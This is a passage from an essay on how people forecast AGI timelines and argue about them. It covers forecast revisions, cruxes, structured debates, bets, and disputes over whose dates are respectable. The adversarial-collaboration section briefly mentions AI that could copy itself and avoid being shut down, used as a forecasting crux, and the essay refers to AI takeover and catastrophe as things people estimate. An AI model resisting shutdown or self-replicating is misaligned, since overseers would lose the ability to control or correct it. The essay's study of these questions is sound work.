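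The April revision shows how easy it is to count evidence twice. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists new time-horizon results, including one for Claude Opus 4.6, and estimates that horizons are doubling faster. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought automated coding would require, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast for automated coding about six months earlier. The change may well be right, but Opus 4.6 supported both the faster trend and the lower requirement, so it counts as separate evidence for the second only if Kokotajlo saw something in the model that its time horizon didn't already measure.

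In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon automated coding required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred new method extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, measured as the speed-up minus 1 so that no help counts as zero. They felt somewhat more confident because their methods had improved.

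Less than three months later, METR's figures surprised them. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. They then kept only the simulated futures in which AI reached that speed-up, which is a way of applying Bayes' rule by simulation. In those futures, the median date for AI that could replace human researchers was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

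The filtering relies on the few simulated futures that matched a result to which the model had given a very low probability. Such an unlikely result should also raise doubts about the model or METR's measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model and reached no firm conclusion. thezvi put the chance of AI that could replace human researchers arriving in 2027 at less than 50%.

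Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a lot, but that doesn't show that he changes his mind too often. In 2023, he gave a 50% chance that AI could replace nearly all remote workers by 2027. His distribution of March 2026 gave a less than 27% chance of AI that matches top experts by the end of 2027. In November, the group gave this a 35–65% chance. If we take 20% for March and 50% for November, his squared changes add up to 0.18, and his uncertainty is no lower than when he began. The perfect forecaster who saw two conflicting studies had the same total. The wording of the event also changed between his forecasts, so part of the movement may not be a change of mind.

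These reversals have much less effect on the probability of AGI by 2076. If forecaster A's median moved from 9 years to 3 and σ stayed the same, the chance of AGI within 50 years would rise from about 94% to over 99%.

### Signs of bad updating

Some forecasters change their estimate after every new model. Companies usually release a model when it is better than the last one, and they advertise its best scores. Someone who starts at 50% and adds two points for each of 20 releases ends at 90%, although they could have predicted nearly all of the improvements. The AI Futures Project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. A quarterly schedule makes it easier to judge several results together against the expected trend.

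Others change the definition. Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI told *The Guardian* that "AGI" made sense when AI systems were very narrow but means less now that they are fairly general. That is a good reason to choose a clearer term. But a believer who lowers the threshold until today's systems pass, or a sceptic who raises it after each advance, hasn't learned anything about the original claim. Cotra changed her threshold openly, so readers could see how much the change contributed to her new estimate. Forecasters who change the definition should also give an estimate for the old one.

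People who copy the group can change their forecasts a great deal without learning much. Someone who followed the crowd to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in November 2026 may have ended up where they started. Barnett at least listed other people's revisions as a separate reason, so a reader who already knew about them could leave that reason out.

Admitting a mistake doesn't prove that someone has learned from it, and to judge the admission we need to know what they predicted before. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (19 November 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is more useful because it gives the error in numbers. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as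 on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it was only a third to a half as long as on METR's. This error is a reason to expect faster progress on work that a computer can check, and a much weaker reason to expect it everywhere.

It is most worrying when a forecaster has never said what would count against their view. Someone at 90% for AGI by 2076 could say now that they will drop to 70% if, by 2036, companies have used a thousand times more computation and AI still can't manage a week of ordinary office work. Someone at 10% could say that they will rise to 50% if AI runs a research laboratory for a year without human help. If neither can name such a result, their probabilities will probably be the same in 2036 whatever happens.

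## How to conduct the argument: cruxes, structured debates and bets

Two people who have each named a result that would change their mind may find that the two results have nothing in common. To make progress, they need a crux that they share, meaning a question whose answer would move both their estimates. They can look for one in this order:

1. Agree on a threshold for AGI and write it down.
2. Exchange probabilities for three dates, such as 2036, 2050 and 2076.
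3. Work out which period they disagree about most.
4. Each name evidence that would move their estimate for 2076, and say how far.
5. From the evidence that matters to both, pick whatever they can observe soonest.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The first step deals with definitions. Moral premises have no bearing on when AGI will arrive, so two people arguing about whether anyone should build it are no longer debating the timeline.

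Suppose Maya gives AGI a 15% chance by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2076, while Leo gives 10%, 25% and 40%. To find where they differ most, they calculate the chance that AGI arrives in each period if it hasn't arrived earlier.

| Period | Maya | Leo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 15% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 2037–2050 | 41% | 17% | 3.5 |
| 2051–2076 | 80% | 20% | 16 |

Maya and Leo nearly agree about the next ten years, so arguing about the latest model wouldn't help them resolve their disagreement. They disagree mainly about the 2050s and later, when Maya expects researchers to build AGI even if today's methods have failed. Leo expects researchers to still lack a basic idea, which he thinks is a way for AI to learn from experience. They agree to check by the end of 2031 whether an AI system can start an office job and improve over three months as much as a new employee would.

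| | Chance that it can | AGI by 2076 now | If it can | If it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60% | 90% | 94% | 84% |
| Leo | 15% | 40% | 74% | 34% |

Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so any narrowing they expect has to come from the other person. Maya expects Leo's estimate to average (0.6 × 74%) + (0.4 × 34%), or 58%, which would cut the gap from 50 points to 32. Leo expects Maya's to average 85.5%, which would cut it only to 45.5. If they gave the event the same probability, neither would expect the gap to narrow. A useful crux is therefore something they disagree about that also matters to the main claim.

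### A written argument from 2025

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a written dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both favour a halt to AGI development but disagree about how soon AGI could arrive. Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI capable of rapidly improving itself without limit would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen gave AGI about a 1% chance or less by the end of 2030. Demski admitted that his median estimate had swung between a few years and several decades, depending on whom he had talked to last.

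Demski argued that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated, and offered a better one. Companies had already found two ways past the limits of imitation. First they trained models on people's judgements of which answers were better, which helps because people can recognise better answers than they can write. Then they trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, where the limit is whatever we can test. He expected more changes of this kind, and thought AI would help researchers find them faster.

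Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence requires several deep ideas about how minds learn, and he sees little sign that AI researchers have them. He argued that models had improved mainly by absorbing human knowledge, which companies can't repeat, so nobody should simply extend the trend. He compared Demski to someone who sees carriages with one, two, four and then eight horses and concludes that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. People did build more powerful vehicles, but they needed other inventions.

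Demski then flagged a possible double crux, or shared crux: whether the methods and training data that companies are likely to use soon contain "the important stuff". Benson-Tilsen doubted that the data contain it, because people publish their results and leave out the false starts and discarded ideas that led to them. Demski expected models to develop the missing habits of thought as they were trained on harder problems. They had no agreed way to test this.

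From there the exchange mostly stalled. Benson-Tilsen kept asking what Demski saw in current AI that justified such confidence. Demski compared them to two people squinting at a distant object that one thinks is a truck and the other thinks is a grain silo. Asking "What do you think you see?" doesn't help them, but asking what colour the silo is or pointing out the truck's wheels might. They also disagreed on what "creativity" meant, and Demski worried that people would keep redefining it as whatever AI couldn't yet do.

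When Demski asked for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen objected that benchmarks favour short tasks with clear results, so they are a poor test of general intelligence. But he named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match current models with 300 times less training data. The last is the easiest to check because it includes a number, whereas someone has to judge what counts as "interesting" or "insightful". OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved a famous mathematical problem doesn't settle the prediction about concepts, since solving a problem doesn't require inventing an interesting concept.

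Near the end, Demski wrote out what would have to happen for AI to start rapidly improving itself before 2030. Either one or two more changes in training would have to produce AI capable of major innovations, or larger training runs alone would have to do so before the money ran out around 2028. He then lowered his estimate to about 30%, which cut his odds by a factor of 2.3, although the two had not resolved the double crux or agreed on what creativity meant.

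A reader who also doubted Demski's dates thought the argument should have been about agency, the ability to get things done over a long period. Claude had made terrible decisions when running a small vending-machine business, and the reader knew of no language model that had finished a Pokémon game without people adjusting its supporting software during the game. If models became competent agents, the reader would give short timelines at least a 75% chance. When another commenter asked what would count as competent, the reader agreed that a time horizon of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough.

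This crux was easier to observe, but people could still dispute whether it had been met, because the answer depends on which tasks count as realistic. Claude Mythos Preview would probably pass on METR's tests, but perhaps not on ordinary tasks inside AI companies, where the Redwood Research author estimated much shorter time horizons.

Agency also wasn't a crux for Benson-Tilsen, so settling the reader's question would have done little to change his mind, though it could have changed the reader's. He replied that he wouldn't be very surprised to see self-driving cars and AI-run vending machines soon, and that he didn't consider agency a strong sign of catastrophe within five years.

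### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

After its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts hardly converged on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more structured approach called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 people concerned about AI were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (the project's funder) and others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

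The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much.

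They also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weaker cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues note that we should expect such small effects when people disagree a lot, because if one question could bring them much closer, they would probably disagree less already.

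The groups agreed far more about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what it would do.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 1.2 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 200 |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

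The concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that many tasks would still need people, or that AI would need physical abilities to do great harm. So superforecasters who are "sceptical about AI" don't necessarily doubt AGI. As with LEAP's forecast, though, a 90% chance by 2100 doesn't mean a 90% chance by 2076.

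Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The two-year challenge

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a much quicker test. Most of the famous researchers on a conference panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require working out what a pronoun refers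 to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months he had heard of a big improvement, though not to 80%.

Challenging a skeptic to name something small that AI won't do in the next two years tests whether their long forecast comes from a model of how AI progresses. Someone who rules out AGI for thirty years is claiming that many things won't happen, so they should be able to rule out one small thing in the next two. If they can't, they may just be repeating what respectable people say.

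But a silent panel is weak evidence of this. To answer well, the panelists had to consider everything AI might attempt and pick the easiest feat that still seemed nearly impossible, and they risked looking foolish if they were wrong. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was also present and could have put his company to work on whatever they named. More basically, long-term forecasts needn't depend on short-term ones. Climate scientists can predict warming without knowing next week's weather, and a person who thinks AGI needs a new idea may have no opinion about the next two years of test results.

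A fairer version would give people a few days to name ten feats, each of which they are 95% sure AI won't achieve. If the feats are independent and the 95% estimates are right, there is only about a 1% chance that AI will achieve three or more of them, so someone who sees that happen should also become less sure of their long-term forecast. Believers can take the reverse test by naming ten feats they are 95% sure AI *will* achieve. For the 50-year claim, a sceptic should also be able to say what AI won't manage by 2046.

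### Putting money on it

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by listing seven milestones and betting that AI would reach no more than one of them. The milestones included high scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a training run costing $1 billion. They also included a robot that could handle the dishes and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

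They offered even odds for the start of 2026, or 3 to 1 in their own favour for the start of 2030. Anyone taking the 2030 bet would risk $3 to win $1, so would need to be more than 75% sure of winning. Readers objected that someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance could consistently refuse this bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so that person should give them a much higher chance than 30%.

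Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu in December of that year. Barnett wrote that it had been a bad bet even for someone who expected AGI to arrive late, because anyone familiar with the tests could have seen that the predictions were poor. For example, random guessing would score 25% on the knowledge test.

The bet was useful because it publicly exposed a mistake years before anyone could have settled an argument about AGI. But the mistake was about test scores, and Barnett had said from the start that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. In *Updating my AI timelines*, written between the offer and the concession, he said he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039, provided there was no coordinated delay or unrelated catastrophe and he wasn't fundamentally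 wrong. Bettors can handle such conditions by agreeing to return the stakes if any condition isn't met.

Bets are harder to arrange when one side expects a catastrophe. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win, so no odds make the bet worth taking. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in their bet on whether doomsday will come by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him a payout if the world is still here then.

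Suppose the sceptic pays *X* today and the believer pays back *Y* after *t* years if there has been no catastrophe. The believer gives catastrophe a probability *p*, the sceptic gives it *s*, and either could earn a return of *r* elsewhere. Both expect to gain if

*X*(1 + *r*)^*t* / (1 − *s*) < *Y* < *X*(1 + *r*)^*t* / (1 − *p*)

For $100 over four years at 5% a year, with *p* at 30% and *s* at 1%, any repayment between $123 and $173 suits both sides. The bet is in effect an expensive loan to the believer. If a bank would lend at 8%, the believer would owe it only $136, and so shouldn't promise the sceptic more than that.

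The sceptic also needs some assurance that the believer will still have the money to pay. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a real €10,000 bet of this kind. A commenter argued that it makes little sense for the believer to lock up twice the sum received, plus extra collateral, when they could spend that money now. Collateral protects the sceptic but takes away much of what the believer gains from being paid early.

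Explosive growth causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose AGI would make you so rich that an extra dollar would matter to you only a fifth as much as it does now. If you give AGI by 2036 a 50% chance, a $100 bet on it is worth making only if you could win more than $500. A stranger who saw you turn down anything less might conclude that you gave AGI only a 17% chance. Prepayment helps here too, because you receive the money before AGI makes it worth less to you.

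A bet on 2076 would also take a long time to pay out. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $1,150 in fifty years, so even someone certain of doubling their money would do better to invest it. The bettors could invest the stakes, but many won't live to collect. A commenter made a similar complaint about the 2030 bet, in which the winner would earn 33% over nearly eight years. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to use a series of two-year contracts instead.

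A 50-year claim needs intermediate milestones that provide evidence about the later date. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will come within five years, in response to Burja's remark that he would bet on it in perhaps the next 20 to 50 years, but not in the next five. If Burja won, the result would match his longer forecast, and the researcher could still agree with him about the following decades.

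Maya and Leo could bet on the office-job question, to which Maya gives 60% and Leo gives 15%. If Leo sells Maya a ticket for $37.50 that pays $100 if AI succeeds, each expects to gain $22.50. They could also bet on what probability LEAP's experts will give in 2031 for AGI by 2076. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. A bet on the experts' forecast would be settled long before 2076 and still concern the right date, though the experts may only be following fashion.

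### Arguments that miss the claim

People often explain why someone holds a view instead of answering it. Sceptics say that believers are frightened, want to live to see AGI, or have a financial interest in it, while believers say that sceptics can't face what is coming. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how scientists discuss risk in public, criticises the journal *Nature* for doing this in an editorial. The editorial compared warnings about AI to a magician's sleight of hand and said that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies attract investment. The claim about investment may be true, but it doesn't answer the warnings from Stuart Russell of Berkeley and other leading scientists.

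Motives matter when we have to take someone's word, as with a chief executive's hints about an unreleased model, but much less when we can check each step of an argument ourselves. A simple test is to imagine hearing the same argument from someone with the opposite motive. If it would still be a good argument, we should answer it.

Many arguments also go wrong because people confuse the 10-year claim with the 50-year claim. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of AGI within seven years at essentially zero. Someone who had given AGI a 25% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2076, and who fully accepts this without changing their view of the later years, should still give 87% for 2076. Bouchard and Benson-Tilsen both say which years they mean, but people who repeat their arguments may not. People who expect AGI within 50 years make the reverse mistake when they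 refuse to give up on 2030 because they think the later date depends on it.

People can also choose whichever comparison gives the answer they want. In the 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen compared the ideas AGI needs to insights that most scientists never have. Demski compared them to improvements in algorithms and rocket engines, which good engineers make several times in a career. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

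To guard against this, both people should list their comparisons before working out what each one implies, and then use all of them. Davidson's comparison with other hard technologies gives AGI a 30% chance by 2076 on his optimistic reading and 12% on his cautious one, while his comparison with mathematical conjectures gives 17%. Weighting these differently could make Maya's and Leo's odds differ by a factor of only about 3. Their estimates of 90% and 40% imply odds that differ by a factor of 13.5, so most of their disagreement must come from how they read the evidence.

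## When an unusual probability is respectable and when it is not

Neither Maya's 90% nor Leo's 40% would draw much comment from AI researchers today. In 2010, many researchers would probably have doubted the judgement of anyone who gave either number. Better evidence explains part of that change, and fashion explains some of the rest.

People who call a probability respectable may mean that it is acceptable, so someone can state it among experts without losing standing. They may mean that it is defensible, because the evidence allows it. Or they may mean that whoever holds it does so responsibly, knowing what it depends on and what would change it.

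A professor who gave AGI by 2060 a 0.1% chance in 2010 because her colleagues laughed at the idea would have held an acceptable view, but not a defensible one. Even the cautious prior from earlier, with *b* = 299, gave about 12% at that time. To go from 12% to 0.1%, she needed evidence about 140 times as probable if AGI wasn't coming by 2060 as if it was, and she had only her colleagues' laughter. A student who says 55% today after drawing the number from a hat has an acceptable and defensible figure, but doesn't hold it responsibly, because the draw isn't evidence about AGI.

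Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, is a harder case. By one account, his median date for AGI in 2008 was 2028, and he kept to roughly that date afterwards. Few of his colleagues would have accepted it then. It is less clear whether the evidence justified it, since the same cautious prior gave only a 5% chance of AGI in the following twenty years. To reach 50%, he would have needed evidence with a Bayes factor of about 18, before deep learning's first great successes. If AGI does arrive in 2028, that will be evidence of his good judgement, but we still won't know whether other people should have agreed with him in 2008.

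### What people could say, and when

One LessWrong writer says they ignored the possibility of AGI within a lifetime until about 2018, and now calls this an error. The writer thinks a calm observer should have given AGI within 50 years a probability above 10%, but that AI experts almost universally ridiculed or ignored the idea. The writer recalls old interviews with about a dozen of these experts in which only Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, took it seriously.

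This complaint benefits from hindsight, but the 10% figure hardly depends on hindsight, since the cautious prior alone gave about that much. The writer doesn't extend the complaint to exact dates. Legg and Moravec now look prescient, but dozens of other people who named dates were wrong, and an outsider had no good way to tell Legg and Moravec from the rest.

Ridicule can affect what people think as well as what they say. Another reader recalled that in 2016 they gave about a 20% chance that developers could reach AGI just by scaling up existing methods. Academic peers frowned on even that estimate. The reader thinks this pressure made it harder to feel what a 20% chance implied and delayed their move into AI safety work.

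Researchers were less dismissive in surveys than in their public remarks, at least in 2016, when their median answer to the "every task" question was 2061. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) went to great lengths to defend a much weaker claim, that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Open Philanthropy itself called this view "very contentious".

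Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He reviewed surveys, trends in computing power and past false alarms. He gave most weight to discussions with a few young researchers, including Dario Amodei, about which problems AI still had to solve. None of these problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. He admitted that he hadn't documented many of these conversations, so he couldn't expect outsiders to find the case very convincing.

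Karnofsky's forecast required only a small update from a prior, which doesn't usually take 8,500 words to defend. After sixty years of research, a prior with *b* = 299 gives 5% for the next twenty years, and one with *b* = 99 gives 11%. If we treat transformative AI as AGI, he needed a Bayes factor of about 2 on the first prior and no update on the second.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described how far opinion had moved in a 2025 essay for her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. Before ChatGPT, she wrote, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might come in as little as 10 or 20 years, so the world should start preparing. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, says many firm defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, a forecast that would once have counted as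 a short timeline.

Which forecasts seem respectable still depends on the audience. A reader of Toner's essay reported that when someone asked a room of computational physicists in early 2025 whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader added that people in technology may know as little about physics as physicists know about the latest AI. Among people who work on AI, longer forecasts can be the ones that need defending. A researcher whose median estimate was that remote work would be automated in 20 years complained in 2025 that many colleagues treated one to ten years as the default and expected arguments from anyone who disagreed.

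### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked publicly whether the wish to look respectable had misdirected the money for AI safety. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had promoted late dates for AGI and low estimates of risk over views he considered saner, and that the late dates had controlled the funding. His main examples were Cotra's 2020 report, whose median date was 30 years away, and Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him to expect the foundation to judge funding requests from his Machine Intelligence Research Institute by roughly these views.

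Yudkowsky compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship. While someone else is urging everyone to the lifeboats, this passenger announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. Yudkowsky argued that such an institution wants to look daring but rewards opinions that aren't extreme enough. By his account, when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, all the prize money went to people arguing for later dates or lower risk.

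Yudkowsky did not accept conceding a 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. He treated that number as evidence of complacency, although nine years earlier Karnofsky had needed a long essay to make it acceptable.

People who knew Open Philanthropy from the inside gave a different account. One said that many staff had median forecasts of less than 30 years, and that most of the safety funding seemed to be aimed at cases where AI came sooner and was more dangerous than the published reports suggested, because staff thought they could do more good in those cases. Someone who had worked on Davidson's later model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, said that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson published it soon after ChatGPT came out because he had spent the year since then adding features and answering reviewers, not because the foundation was waiting for the idea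 to become fashionable.

These replies are recollections and impressions, and nobody produced a breakdown of the grants. They still answer the claim that late AGI dates determined funding fairly well. They answer the complaint about publicity less well, because Open Philanthropy was best known for a median estimate of 2050, whatever its staff believed.

Yudkowsky's charge against Oxford has a clearer answer. In 2017, eight people at an exercise for staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive, without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. So seven of the eight thought AGI was more likely than not within 50 years, when many experts elsewhere considered that a fringe idea.

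Some people kept short timelines private for reasons other than embarrassment. A participant in the dispute recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as something like senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience not to repeat this. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. Published forecasts from those years, and any average of them, may therefore have put AGI later than the best-informed people privately did.

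The participants also disagreed about whose forecast looked more accurate. One guessed that Cotra's median would have been about 2056 for the kind of AI Yudkowsky fears, which could kill everyone and run the economy without them. Yudkowsky had published no distribution, so the commenter inferred a date from his doomsday bet with Caplan, which ends in 2030, and a December 2022 post. The post said that parents conceiving a child then might "have a fair chance" of seeing it start kindergarten, which would be around September 2028. The commenter argued that Cotra will have been closer if AI able to destroy humanity comes after 2037, and put the chance of that at about 50%.

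Forecasts can be too early as well as too late. The same commenter pointed to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 and to the *AI 2027* scenario, and thought that Cotra deserves some credit for resisting these dates if they prove much too early. Yudkowsky objected that he had never offered a rival date. He had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her dates were too late. That is a legitimate criticism of a model, but it makes his own view hard to score. The dispute hardly matters for the 50-year claim, because Cotra's median and any date one could reasonably infer from Yudkowsky's remarks both fall well within 50 years.

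### A year in the title

The dispute extended to the title of *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky said he had disapproved of it because it would gain attention in 2025 but lose credibility in 2027, and more cooperative people would share that loss. He had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs".

Members of the team replied that they would probably have changed the title if he had complained in time, since they had interviewed him early in the project. Kokotajlo looked up his own ranking of the candidate titles. He had put "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better, but someone else pointed out that the scenario contained only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like.

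Another commenter doubted that the title mattered, arguing that nobody will complain if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would have looked foolish too if it isn't. Others defended the title because it attracted readers, or because people who believe AGI is that close should say so prominently enough for others to correct them later.

Ord thinks the title of AI 2027 will do some damage. He writes for Forethought that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain. Many news outlets reported 2027 as a firm prediction, although the team had presented it as an illustration. Even by the group's own estimate of November 2026, there is a substantial chance that 2027 will pass without AI that matches top experts.

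If that happens, people who never named 2027 will suffer too. Maya gave AGI only a 15% chance by 2036, but she may still hear that "you people" said 2027. She can fairly answer that an uneventful 2027 hardly affects her forecast for 2076. It would count significantly against the early dates in *AI 2027*.

### Four standards

The simplest rule for judging unusual probabilities that doesn't depend on fashion is a permitted range. In late 2022, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. One participant in the Open Philanthropy dispute thought the lower limit was helpful and the upper one strangely unhelpful.

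Karnofsky was writing only about takeover, and a range like his can't work as a general rule for dates. If each of the next eleven decades must have at least a 10% chance of being the one in which AGI arrives, the chances add up to at least 110%. The rule would also apply regardless of what is being claimed, but AGI by the end of next week deserves much less than 10%, whatever probability someone gives to AGI by 2076.

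We can still use a range to tell when someone needs unusually strong evidence. Going from 50% to 59% takes a Bayes factor of only 1.4. Going from 90% to 99% is also a change of nine points, but it takes a factor of 11, because the odds rise from 9:1 to 99:1. Going from 10% down to 1% takes equally strong evidence in the other direction. People who casually say "99%" to mean "very likely", or "1%" to mean "I doubt it", are therefore claiming far more than they may realise.

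Having reasons is a better standard, but someone can have many bad reasons. Yudkowsky accuses Carlsmith of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, but that result may be low only because the person listed too many steps or forgot that AGI could arrive by another route. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% is open to the same objection, but because they published all ten of their probabilities, a critic can say which ones are too low.

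Good judges may also be unable to explain their reasons, or free to share only some of them. Karnofsky's undocumented conversations gave outsiders little to check, but he did explain what would have lowered his estimate below 10%, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, or advisers who had given lower odds. He also gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. This suggests he wasn't saying 10% about everything that sounded futuristic, though it doesn't prove that his 10% was right.

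Openness to scoring protects us from people who explain well but predict badly. But a good record on one subject may mean little on another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would rightly ignore this prediction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they also compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. With the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

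Track records reveal overconfidence much sooner. Someone who makes 100 independent claims at 99.9% confidence and gets three wrong has almost certainly been overconfident, because if each claim really had a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance of getting three or more wrong would be less than 1 in 6,000. When someone makes a claim about 2076, only their predictions about earlier milestones can be scored in time to matter.

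The last test is willingness to revise. Someone at exactly 100% fails it, since no Bayes factor can lower infinite odds. Someone at 99.9% can still revise, but must be willing to drop to about 91% on seeing evidence that is 100 times as probable if they are wrong as if they are right. Willingness to revise counts for little, though, unless the person has said beforehand what evidence would change their estimate.

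### Four people and their numbers

The table applies these standards to specific probabilities of AGI by 2076. It gives the Bayes factor needed to reach each probability from Laplace's rule (41%) and from Davidson's central choice of *b* = 299 (12%). The last column supposes that someone who holds that probability turns out to be wrong, and shows how many times more probability a forecaster at 50% would have given to what happened.

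| Probability | From 41% | From 12% | Penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 against | 4 against | 17 |
| 50% | 1.4 for | 7 for | 1 |
| 90% | 13 for | 66 for | 5 |
| 99.9% | 1,400 for | 7,400 for | 500 |

Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance within 50 years may seem like a crank to AI researchers and sensible to everyone else. They don't need extraordinary evidence, particularly if they start from 12%, but they need more than examples of overexcited companies or of what today's models can't do. If today's methods have a 1% chance of producing AGI by 2076, the total comes to 3% only if all other methods together have about a 2% chance, which is a very confident claim about fifty years of research that hasn't happened yet.

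An argument that AGI is impossible could support a 3% probability of AGI by 2076. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and gives it a 30% chance by 2076 if it is possible, arrives at 3%. That estimate is responsible if they have read the replies to van Rooij and colleagues or to Landgrebe and Smith and can say where those replies fail. The replies look strong enough that being 90% sure is hard to defend, so 3% is probably too low. But even if their argument is mistaken, others can examine it, so the mistake is no reason to stop listening to them.

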